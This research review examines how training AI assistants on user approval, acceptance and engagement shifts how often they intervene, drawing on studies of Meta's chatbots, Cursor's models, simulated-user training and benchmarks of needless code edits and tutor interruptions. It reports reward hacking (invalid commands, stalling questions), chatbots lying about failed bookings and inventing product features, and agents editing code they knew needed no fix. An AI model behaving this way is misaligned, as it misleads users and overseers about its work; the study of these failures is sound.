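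One of their reasons was that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final, concrete answer. A reward model trained on those clicks therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. But asking a question is often how an assistant finds out that no help is needed. If the assistant had asked the programmer with the working script where her error message appeared, she might have realised that it came from another program. A reward model like this one would score that question below an immediate rewrite.

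Nie and colleagues found other distortions. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, which matches what Han and colleagues saw with hearts. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed widely between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could predict ratings from the type of conversation without considering the quality of the answer. It could also attribute the user's satisfaction with earlier messages to the latest one.

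The team had also seen the effects of optimizing too hard for a learned score. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the twelfth version's answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% to 65% that was usual for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, users who engaged with the characters did so 2.9% less than before. The team concluded that the version had learned to produce answers that scored well with the reward model rather than answers people liked, and afterwards tried to keep such rates below 65%.

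Meta still used predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation to help rank several candidate answers, and then trained the chatbot to imitate the best. This optimizes for approval less strongly than direct reinforcement learning does, but an answer that users would reward for bad reasons can still move up the ranking. Meta also used a week-long A/B test of engagement as the final evaluation of each version, measuring how regularly and how much people used the characters.

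In those tests, the tenth version of the model could send images that users had not requested during a chat. Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of engagement in that version, which raised the regularity of use by 2.1%, though other improvements contributed. People using a product meant for entertainment may enjoy an unexpected picture, and the result does not show that the pictures were unnecessary. But an unrequested warning or repair that kept people coming back would do just as well on an engagement test, whether or not they needed it.

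### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor used feedback from its users to train an autocomplete model that interrupts less. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next change to her code and may display it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor records which suggestions users accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version:

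- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that she rejects
- 0 for showing nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns an average reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At 10%, the average is −0.15, and showing nothing is better. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

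The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, users would have rejected almost all the suggestions that the new model left out.

Cursor's Tab is the best evidence among these systems that training on user reactions can encourage restraint. It can do so because programmers can reject a suggestion before it changes anything, and because Cursor scored showing no suggestion above showing one that would probably be rejected. A thumbs-up button on a finished repair has neither feature. Tab's reward still depends on acceptance, though, so in the simplified version an accepted suggestion would earn 0.75 whether it saved the programmer ten minutes of work or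 none.

Jain recounts that in 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found a separate filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that competes with Cursor, which suppressed any suggestion scoring below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion. Such a filter withholds poor suggestions after the model has produced them, whereas Cursor trained its model not to make them.

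### Cursor's Composer and the drift towards too few edits

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on users' reactions. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) from user sessions, converts users' responses into reward, adjusts the model, runs it through a set of tests and releases it if it has not become noticeably worse.

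In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training raised the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and lowered dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both measures are more informative than an immediate thumbs-up because a user can delete a bad edit or complain about it later. But neither is likely to detect a harmless, redundant edit, such as a duplicate error check that nobody deletes.

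Composer also learned to avoid negative reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor responded by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid overeager editing, but because of a flaw in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline because it was monitoring that rate, and changed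 the reward to stabilise it.

Composer drifted in the opposite direction from the one the popularity paradox would suggest. Meta's thumbs-up data undervalued clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many of them. This is probably because a system that asked a question missed the praise for a concrete answer in Meta's data, but avoided the penalty for a bad edit at Cursor. Training therefore pushes a system toward holding back or acting depending on how the developer scores one against the other.

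Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to detect with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving. This is persuasive for an assistant that keeps asking questions when the user wants code, but less so for an unneeded edit that leaves the program working, since the user may not notice a problem. Jackson and colleagues also expect future versions to work for hours before reporting back, so that users will judge a complete result instead of each edit. This should improve feedback on whether the result works, but users would have even less idea which changes had been necessary.

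### What is known about practice in 2026

The clearest evidence of current practice is Cursor's March 2026 description of training Composer on live user reactions. The March 2026 paper on Meta's characters covers models Meta deployed up to April 2025, so it is weaker evidence of what the company does now.

OpenAI used preference data well beyond the thumbs ratings in one update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. People involved in the training say, in a passage quoted by the blogger ziyunli, that the company called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement in OpenAI's own tests of science and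 reasoning. Users' preferences evidently differed from what those tests measured, though a friendlier answer can be worth having even if it is no better at science.

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let more users try models and comment on them before release. The tests would help the company catch faults it already knows to look for. It would learn little about unneeded help from the additional comments unless users could tell they had not needed it.

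Commercial pressure to please users has continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that the company watches whether people return because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but a user who wrongly believes that an assistant rescued her code also has a reason to return.

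These accounts omit most of what outsiders need to judge the risk. OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave thumbs ratings in the April update, and its 2025 statements do not establish what its 2026 models train on. Anthropic also collects thumbs-up ratings, which Sharma and colleagues analysed, but it does not necessarily train on them. Cursor tracks how often Composer edits code, but has not published how many of those edits were needed.

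## What does training on approval do to the rate of intervention?

Training on approval can make an AI system intervene too often or too rarely. Which of these happens depends largely on how often users discover that they did not need the help, and on how heavily the reward penalises the system when they do. The small model below makes this relation exact, using invented numbers that do not describe any real product.

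### A threshold for intervening

Suppose an assistant spots a possible problem, and the chance that the user needs help with it is *q*. If the assistant stays silent, its reward is 0. If it intervenes, it earns *a* when the user thanks it and loses *d* when she finds that the help was unnecessary. The discovery rate is *v*. (The letters have new meanings in this model.) Users who needed the help always give thanks, and so do users who did not need it but never find out. The expected reward for intervening is then

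*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × [(1 − *v*) × *a* − *v* × *d*]

Training favours intervening whenever this is above 0. For any discovery rate above zero, that means whenever *q* exceeds

1 − *a* ÷ [*v* × (*a* + *d*)]

The threshold is different if the goal is to serve the user's interests. If a necessary intervention brings her a benefit *b* and an unnecessary one does her harm *h*, intervening helps her on average only when *q* exceeds *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*).

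Let *a* = 1, *d* = 2, *b* = 10 and *h* = 1, so that needed help does ten times as much good as unneeded help does harm. The right threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The threshold that training produces varies with the discovery rate.

| Discovery rate | Training favours intervening when the chance of need is above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No minimum | Always intervenes |
| 33% | 0% | Too eager |
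| 37% | 9% | About right |
| 50% | 33% | Too timid |
| 100% | 67% | Far too timid |

If users never discover that help was unneeded, the assistant earns the full reward for intervening even when it is certain that nobody needs help. If they discover it one third of the time, the thanks and penalties for unneeded help cancel out, so any chance of real need gives intervening a positive expected reward. If they discover it half the time, the assistant stays silent at a 30% chance of need, although intervening would bring the user an average gain of 2.3 (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1).

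A developer who knew the discovery rate, *v*, could choose a penalty to match it. With these numbers, the right penalty is 1.1 ÷ *v* − 1, which is 1.2 at a discovery rate of 50% and 21 at a rate of 5%. No penalty works at a rate of zero, because the system never incurs it. Cursor's simplified reward for autocomplete, which has a 25% threshold, is the case in which the user judges every suggestion immediately.

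Discovery rates differ between kinds of help, so a single reward can make the same assistant intervene too little in some areas and too much in others. For example, it might offer too few code suggestions and too much precautionary health advice.

The model leaves out how users react when the system does not intervene. Complaints about missed problems would strengthen the incentive to intervene, while approval for an honest "your code is fine" would weaken it. The model also treats the discovery rate as fixed, although a system may be able to lower it. At a 5% chance of need, cutting the discovery rate by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.285. Training therefore favours anything that makes unneeded help harder to recognise, such as a convincing account of a fault that would never have mattered.

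### Two assistants over 1,000 sessions

The same values show how a developer might choose the worse of two systems. Suppose each system handles 1,000 sessions, the user needs help in 50 of them, and 80% of users thank the system for an intervention whether or not they needed it.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 60 | 400 |
| Needed | 45 | 49 |
| Unnecessary | 15 | 351 |
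| Thanks | 48 | 320 |
| Net value to users | 435 | 139 |

The net value is ten points for each needed intervention minus one for each unnecessary one. Assistant B receives almost seven times as many thanks as A, but its net value is less than a third of A's. B intervenes 340 more times than A and helps four more people, so only about 1% of the extra interventions are needed, and at least 9% would have to be for them to break even.

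Counting thanks per intervention instead of in total would not reveal the problem, because users thank both assistants for 80% of their interventions. B's extra interventions would be worth making only if an unnecessary one did less than about 0.12 points of harm. That might be true of a small hint in the margin, but probably not of an edit that somebody has to review.

### People who see only part of what happened

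Judging help without knowing the user's real need is one case of a more general problem, judging a system from incomplete information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. In their model, the evaluator sees an incomplete record of what the system did, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer whichever record seems more valuable. They prove that if comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same record, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

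Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator is not the best behaviour, it must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. Deceptive inflation means that the system looks better than a comparison system because the evaluator overestimates it more. Overjustification means that the system reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its work but does less good overall. Lang and colleagues liken overjustification to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which keeps her adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

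Their example of overjustification is an assistant that installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The evaluator sees only a log, which by default shows nothing if the second installation succeeds. An optional verbose setting prints a long confirmation instead, which the evaluator would rather not read. Their formula gives 5 for a successful installation and −1 for a failed one. If success and failure are equally likely and the long confirmation subtracts 1, an attempt is worth 2 on average with the default log and 1.5 with the verbose one, while no attempt is worth 0.

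An evaluator who sees no message about NumPy must guess whether the assistant installed it quietly or never tried. If she puts the chance of a quiet success above 30%, training favours skipping the installation, since she will credit the assistant with installing it anyway; below 30%, training favours the verbose setting. Training never favours the quiet attempt, even though it is the best option, because skipping produces the same empty log without the risk of a visible failure. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the assistant's choices matched the predicted thresholds in all but a few cases.

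Both faults have counterparts in unneeded help. An assistant that rightly leaves a script alone may attach a long list of checks to prove it did something, which is close to overjustification. A needless repair that the user mistakes for a necessary one is closer to deceptive inflation. If users thought they had needed every intervention, they would value Assistant B's 400 interventions at 4,000 points instead of 139, and Assistant A's 60 at 600 instead of 435. B can gain this advantage without saying anything false, because when a program works after a fix, users get the impression that the fix was needed.

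Lang and colleagues also find that the problem disappears when an evaluator knows exactly how the system tends to behave and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. Her estimate of the system's value will then be correct on average, even if she sees very little. A user who knew that 88% of Assistant B's interventions were unnecessary could discount her gratitude accordingly. But few users know such a figure about a product, and developers seldom have it either.

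Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's assumptions about people are unrealistic, since real evaluators do not calculate expected values over every possible sequence of events. But experimental evidence supports the premise that beliefs affect feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. To correct for this effect, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating a person's feedback as a response to what she believes the system did, which requires a good model of her beliefs. When Lang and colleagues gave a training algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases. In the fourth, two different sets of values would have produced identical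 feedback.

### Ratings before the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of immediate ratings on a shopping assistant. The assistant knew the price and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A purchase had a real value of −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required, and up to 1 if it had the feature and was cheap. Buying nothing had a value of 0. Another language model played the customers and rated the conversations. As the assistant was trained on these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

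Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try two versions of the assistant. They had trained one on immediate judgments and the other on judgments made after the simulated customer learned something about how the purchase turned out.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
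| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish an assistant that helped people from one that made them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence from real people that approval can fail to reflect the harm a trained system does, although the training data came from simulated customers and the purchases were imaginary.

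Waiting for the outcome worked here because a product without the required feature is a visible failure. It would help less with a needless repair, because the outcome already looks like a success.

### Repeated training on simulated users

Developers may retrain a system many times, each time on reactions to its latest version. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this process. In each round, a chatbot talked to users played by another language model, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those reactions and used the new version in the next round. The starting model was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in most of the test situations before the first round.

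In one of these, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the error. After several rounds of training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it suggested that the user reconsider the trip, for instance because of the weather in New York. This advice was unneeded, since nothing about the trip had changed and the advice helped the chatbot avoid a poor rating.

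In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details about their character. It encouraged harmful habits only in them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

The threshold model shows why this could matter for unneeded help. Suppose half of an assistant's users always discover that help was unnecessary and the other half never do. The average discovery rate of 50% suggests that the assistant will be too timid if it treats all users alike. If it can tell the two groups apart, training favours intervening every time with the users who never find out, and only above a 67% chance of need with the others. An average across all users would hide both the excess intervention in one group and the excess caution in the other.

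Williams and colleagues had little success preventing the harmful behaviour by adding conventional safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to discourage people from making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. A harm filter would be even less likely to remove a redundant but harmless edit.

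The study used simulated users, and its designers chose feedback that the chatbot could exploit. For evidence from people, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which argued that RLHF can make a model better at persuading evaluators of wrong answers. That support has since weakened. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (a co-lead of the simulated-user study), identifies serious bugs in the experiments. In the programming experiment, about 35% of the prompts were cut short, which left the model little chance of earning reward on those problems by being right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected one of the experiments and used a newer model, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate.

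Chandna and colleagues corrected only one experiment, so they did not show that RLHF never misleads people. But their result suggests that training is more likely to make a model persuasive when it cannot give a correct answer. An assistant asked to fix a working script is in a similar position, because there is nothing to repair.

### When acceptance is the reward

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied how GitHub Copilot could interrupt programmers less by learning which suggestions they accept and reject. They compared the time a programmer spends with a suggestion to the time she would spend without it. If rejecting a suggestion costs her only the time spent waiting for it and checking it, the suggestion is worth showing when the chance of acceptance exceeds

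(checking time + waiting time) ÷ (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

For example, if a programmer takes 5 seconds to check a suggestion, never waits for one, and saves 25 seconds by editing it instead of writing the code herself, Copilot should show it only if the chance that she will accept it is above 20%. Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate most of these times reliably, so their practical method relied on predicting whether the programmer would accept a suggestion.

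One study used records of 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. On a test portion of the records, its method could have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. The study could not count suggestions that programmers rejected but still found useful, perhaps as a source of ideas.

Mozannar and colleagues also found a danger in using acceptance to choose between suggestions. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each off at every possible point, and used their model to score how likely each fragment was to be accepted. When the programmer had already written at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring fragment for more than 60 problems covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code. For at least 40, it was a single token, often no more than a word. A short fragment has less room for errors,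 so it can be more likely to be accepted than the full solution while saving much less work.

This bias could raise the number of interruptions. Suppose a solution has seven lines, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. A programmer who accepts only correct code would accept the whole solution 48% of the time if it came in one suggestion. If the lines came one by one, she would accept 6.3 of them on average. A reward for each acceptance would therefore favour seven interruptions over one, even if the single suggestion saved more time.

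The experiment ranked suggestions offline, and nobody trained a code generator on the scores. Mozannar and colleagues also caution that their model had seen only Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short. Cursor's later experience with Tab qualifies the result. With a reward that penalised rejections and took account of suggestion size, Tab made fewer suggestions and users accepted a higher share of them.

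Some newer designs treat need and acceptance separately. *PRISM* (2026) estimates the probability of each and requires more confidence in acceptance when need seems low. *PASK* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unnecessary or badly timed interventions from the value of the help. Either approach could correct the bias in the two-assistant example if the developer could measure need, but developers can't measure it from a record of acceptances.

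### Could the signal reinforce itself?

Unneeded help might become more common with each new version of a system through several feedback loops, for which the evidence varies.

Repeatedly retraining an assistant on approved sessions could make it intervene more often. Suppose an assistant changes 30% of the working scripts it receives. As in the earlier example, 80% of users approve of a change and 40% approve when they hear that their code is fine. If each new version imitates the sessions that users approved, the share of working scripts it changes rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%. If 90% of users instead approve when they hear that their code is fine, the share falls to 23% over the same three rounds. Williams and colleagues showed a similar escalation for other behaviours with simulated users. Cursor does retrain Composer repeatedly on real users, but the drift it reported was towards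 too few edits. An escalation of needless repairs in a real product remains conjecture.

Another feedback loop would come from the lack of data on when an assistant stays silent. The Copilot logs that Mozannar and colleagues used record when the software showed a suggestion and whether the programmer accepted it, but not when it rightly showed nothing. The same kind of log would omit 940 of Assistant A's 1,000 sessions and 600 of Assistant B's. A developer who trained only on the logged sessions would have no examples of an assistant rightly staying silent. This gap in the data is documented, but its effect on later versions is a guess. They could intervene more often, or they could intervene less often, because a filter that wrongly hides some type of suggestion also stops collecting the acceptances that would reveal its mistake.

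Developers can avoid this gap by asking people to judge silence as well as action. *HALO* (2026) did this for agents that offer help unprompted, comparing pairs of models at the same points in the same tasks. In a pair of Qwen models, the one that intervened more often, by 27 percentage points, also gave acceptable responses more often, by 14 points. In a pair of Gemini models, the one that intervened more often, by 29 points, gave acceptable responses less often, by 15 points. Its rate of acceptable interventions was 6 points higher, but its rate of acceptable silences was 21 points lower. The models also differed in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of intervening more, but they show that human judges can prefer restraint when asked to rate it.

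Users' expectations could create a third feedback loop. People who grow used to constant corrections might feel neglected by an assistant that makes none, much as patients who hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they didn't get them. This is mostly conjecture for AI systems. Some users react the opposite way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed flattery and then limited the chatbot to practical tasks. Their withdrawal could reduce the reward for flattery, but it could also distort the ratings. If 70 of 100 users approve of an assistant and 20 of the other 30 leave, its approval rate rises from 70% to 87.5% even though the assistant hasn't improved.

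### How much of the fault lies with approval?

A system may give too much unneeded help before anyone trains it on approval. Researchers have examined this possibility more closely for sycophancy than for intervention. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented language models after each stage of training. Developers train such models to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally, in preference training, to produce answers marked as better than others. On three tests, the models' sycophancy scores after imitation were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

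In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose much more in a later stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%. That stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so preferences were not its target.

Other work gives preferences a larger role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how strongly various reward models favoured agreement, which predicted whether training would make a system more or less sycophantic. These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because preference data that favours agreement may add little to a model that already agrees with nearly everything. None of the three studies tested thumbs-up clicks from a live product.

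*When2Speak* (2026) describes a system that had to decide when to speak in group conversations. After learning to imitate examples, it was too quiet, missing 52% of the moments that called for it to speak. Reinforcement learning cut this to about 20% but made the system interrupt more often when it should have stayed silent. The reward scored accuracy and timing and did not include approval. A rise in needless interventions after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that users' ratings are the cause, unless the developer also trains a version without those ratings for comparison.

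## How often do AI systems intervene when nothing was needed?

AI systems often intervene unnecessarily, even in tests where there is no user to thank them. Three studies from 2026 could check what would have happened without the help. In one, when somebody had already fixed a program, coding agents still edited it in 35% to 65% of cases. In another, about 11% of the blocks of code in an average successful repair were unnecessary. In the third, AI tutors interrupted a simulated student on 90% of problems, including most of those the student would have solved alone. None of the three studies measured users' approval.

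### Bugs that somebody had already fixed

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code by itself. Companies increasingly give bug reports to these agents and let them write the fixes, sometimes without human review. Some reports are out of date because a programmer has already fixed the bug.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested whether agents recognise when a reported bug has already been fixed. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and applied the developers' original fix before the agent started. In the resulting benchmark, FixedBench, an agent could add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to the working code counted as a failure.

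The five models Gloaguen and colleagues tested made unnecessary changes to code that had already been repaired in 35% to 65% of cases. Conditions were favourable, since each agent could run the program and check the change history, where the repair was the latest entry. When the researchers removed the history and left the agent to set up the program itself, the rate rose from 35% to 50% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5% to 47.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Supplying a test that the repaired code already passed lowered the two rates to 27.3% and 30%. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference.

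If a company's agent received 1,000 reports a week and 200 were out of date, it would make 70 needless edits a week at Sonnet's 35% rate. Someone would have to review those edits or let them into the program unreviewed.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than extra reasoning. The table gives the share of already-fixed tasks in which each agent changed the code.

| Instruction to the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
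|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling an agent to check for the bug did not help unless the instruction also allowed it to finish without a fix. Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was already fixed about equally often under the last two instructions, in 79.5% and 81% of runs, but it edited the code far more often when the instruction gave a fix as the only outcome. In some runs, the agent recognized that no fix was needed and changed the code anyway. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the logs, and its labels did not always match human labels.

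In the classified logs of runs where Sonnet received only the report and wrongly edited the code, 87% included a fix for a similar problem instead of the reported one, and 47% included an edit that didn't change the program's behaviour. Some of the fixes for similar problems may have been real improvements, but FixedBench counts them as failures, so its rates probably overstate how often the user would have been at least as well off without the edit.

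Gloaguen and colleagues then tested the reverse case, leaving a weaker model's faulty repair in the code for 150 tasks. The code now needed changes, but Sonnet edited it in only 29.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in about 23%. Both edited this broken code less often than they had edited fixed code. They may have treated the earlier repair as correct. Sonnet solved 27.3% of the same tasks without the faulty repair but only 8.7% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 24.4% to 5.3%.

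The instruction that worked best on fixed code also made the agents less likely to edit badly repaired programs. With it, Sonnet edited 18.7% of these programs and GPT-5.4 mini edited 6.4%. In terms of the threshold model, the instruction made the agents require a higher probability that an edit was needed before acting, but did not make them much better at judging that probability.

The instruction could still be worth using. It did not reduce the agents' success on bugs that nobody had tried to fix. With Sonnet, it prevented 15.5 needless edits per 100 reports of bugs that were already fixed. Sonnet also made 2.7 fewer successful repairs per 100 badly repaired bugs, a difference small enough to be chance. The instruction would probably help a team with many out-of-date reports, but it might not help one whose agents often have to correct one another's faulty repairs.

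### Unneeded code in successful repairs

An agent can also make unnecessary changes when a repair is needed. Agents' patches (the sets of changes they submit) tend to be longer than those of human developers, but length alone does not show whether the additional changes were needed. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) removed the changes one at a time to find out. All three work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes the agent they studied.

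Their method starts with a patch that has passed the tests for its task:

1. Divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Undo one block and leave the others in place.
3. Rerun the tests. If any fails, the block was needed. If all pass, it was not.
4. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

The measure for each patch is then

share needed = blocks whose removal makes a test fail ÷ all blocks

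Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return nothing when it receives an empty date but crashes instead. The agent fixes the crash, adds a check on the input's type, renames a variable and leaves in a line that records debugging information. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so one of the four changes was needed.

They applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. SWE-bench Verified supplied 6,728 of the runs, and the other 932 came from DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks in five languages. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench patch were unneeded, compared with about 20% in a DeepSWE patch.

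The 11% figure gives every patch equal weight, regardless of length, and many patches consist of a single necessary block. Of 14,591 blocks pooled from SWE-bench Verified, 3,753 (about 26%) were unneeded, based on the tests. A reviewer who reads every block would therefore find unneeded code more often than the 11% suggests.

Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts to run the code on further inputs, and found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they checked changed what the program did. For example, a block might raise or suppress an error on an input similar to the one in the bug report. The other 11%, such as duplicate checks, had no visible effect.

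On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but 61% of the edits beyond the necessary code were tests and another 13% were documentation. Many of the tests were useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the repaired programs, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, including some that the benchmark's own tests missed. On DeepSWE, by contrast, most of the extra edits were code.

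#### Do agents over-edit more than people?

By the basic test, agents' code was about as necessary as human developers' code. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of agents' code was needed, compared with 86.4% of developers' code. Of the 18 models, 11 left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did, and three left more, all from Google's Gemini Flash series. On DeepSWE, the averages were 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

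The result reverses under a stricter check. The benchmark's tests do not cover everything a good repair should do, so a block can be useful even if the tests pass without it. For each block that was not needed to pass the tests, Goel and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the program: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch.

| How the developer's version behaved | Share of the agents' unneeded blocks |
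|---|---|
| Like the full patch, so the block counts as needed after all | 35.5% |
| Like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or like neither | 8.4% |
| No difference found between the versions | 11.5% |

After this correction, the average share needed was 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers. Before it, the agents' share was 2.3 percentage points higher than the developers'.

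This check is harder on agents than on developers because it uses the developers' own code as the standard. A developer's block that changes the program's behaviour automatically matches the developer's version and counts as needed, while an agent's block has to match a choice somebody else made. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as needed, agents again scored slightly higher than developers, at 97.8% to 97.0%. The study therefore does not settle whether agents or developers over-edit more, but it does identify 1,586 blocks in which an agent changed behaviour that the developer, fixing the same bug, had left alone.

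The method can also misjudge a block because it removes only one at a time. If an agent adds the same necessary check twice, the tests still pass when either copy is removed alone, so both count as unneeded even though one must stay. Human reviewers have not yet judged whether they would remove the blocks marked as unneeded.

A model with a high success rate can still leave unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved similar shares of SWE-bench tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. A developer who compares models only by how many tasks they solve could therefore choose one that over-edits.

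Goel and colleagues told each model to justify every change in its patch and remove any it could not justify. The models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they removed was necessary. An assistant's explanation of an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was needed.

### Tutors who interrupt too early

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured help that nobody had requested, whereas in both coding studies somebody had asked for a repair. In its benchmark, INT-BENCH, one language model plays a student and another plays a teacher. The student first solves a problem alone, so the researchers know whether it would have succeeded without help. They then give the teacher the correct solution and show it the student's written reasoning, 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher can wait or send the student a message, but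 it can send only one. The student then continues from where it was interrupted.

The 1,500 problems covered debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. Four models acted as teachers, and each received every problem three times. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 43% of the problems without help.

The teachers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning. In a second version of the test, they saw the complete reasoning and learned whether the answer was right before deciding whether to intervene. They intervened in 54% of those episodes, close to the 57% that the student had failed.

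An interruption is a false alarm if the student would have answered correctly without it. The table shows how often each teacher interrupted on those problems without access to the outcome.

| Teacher | Debugging | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
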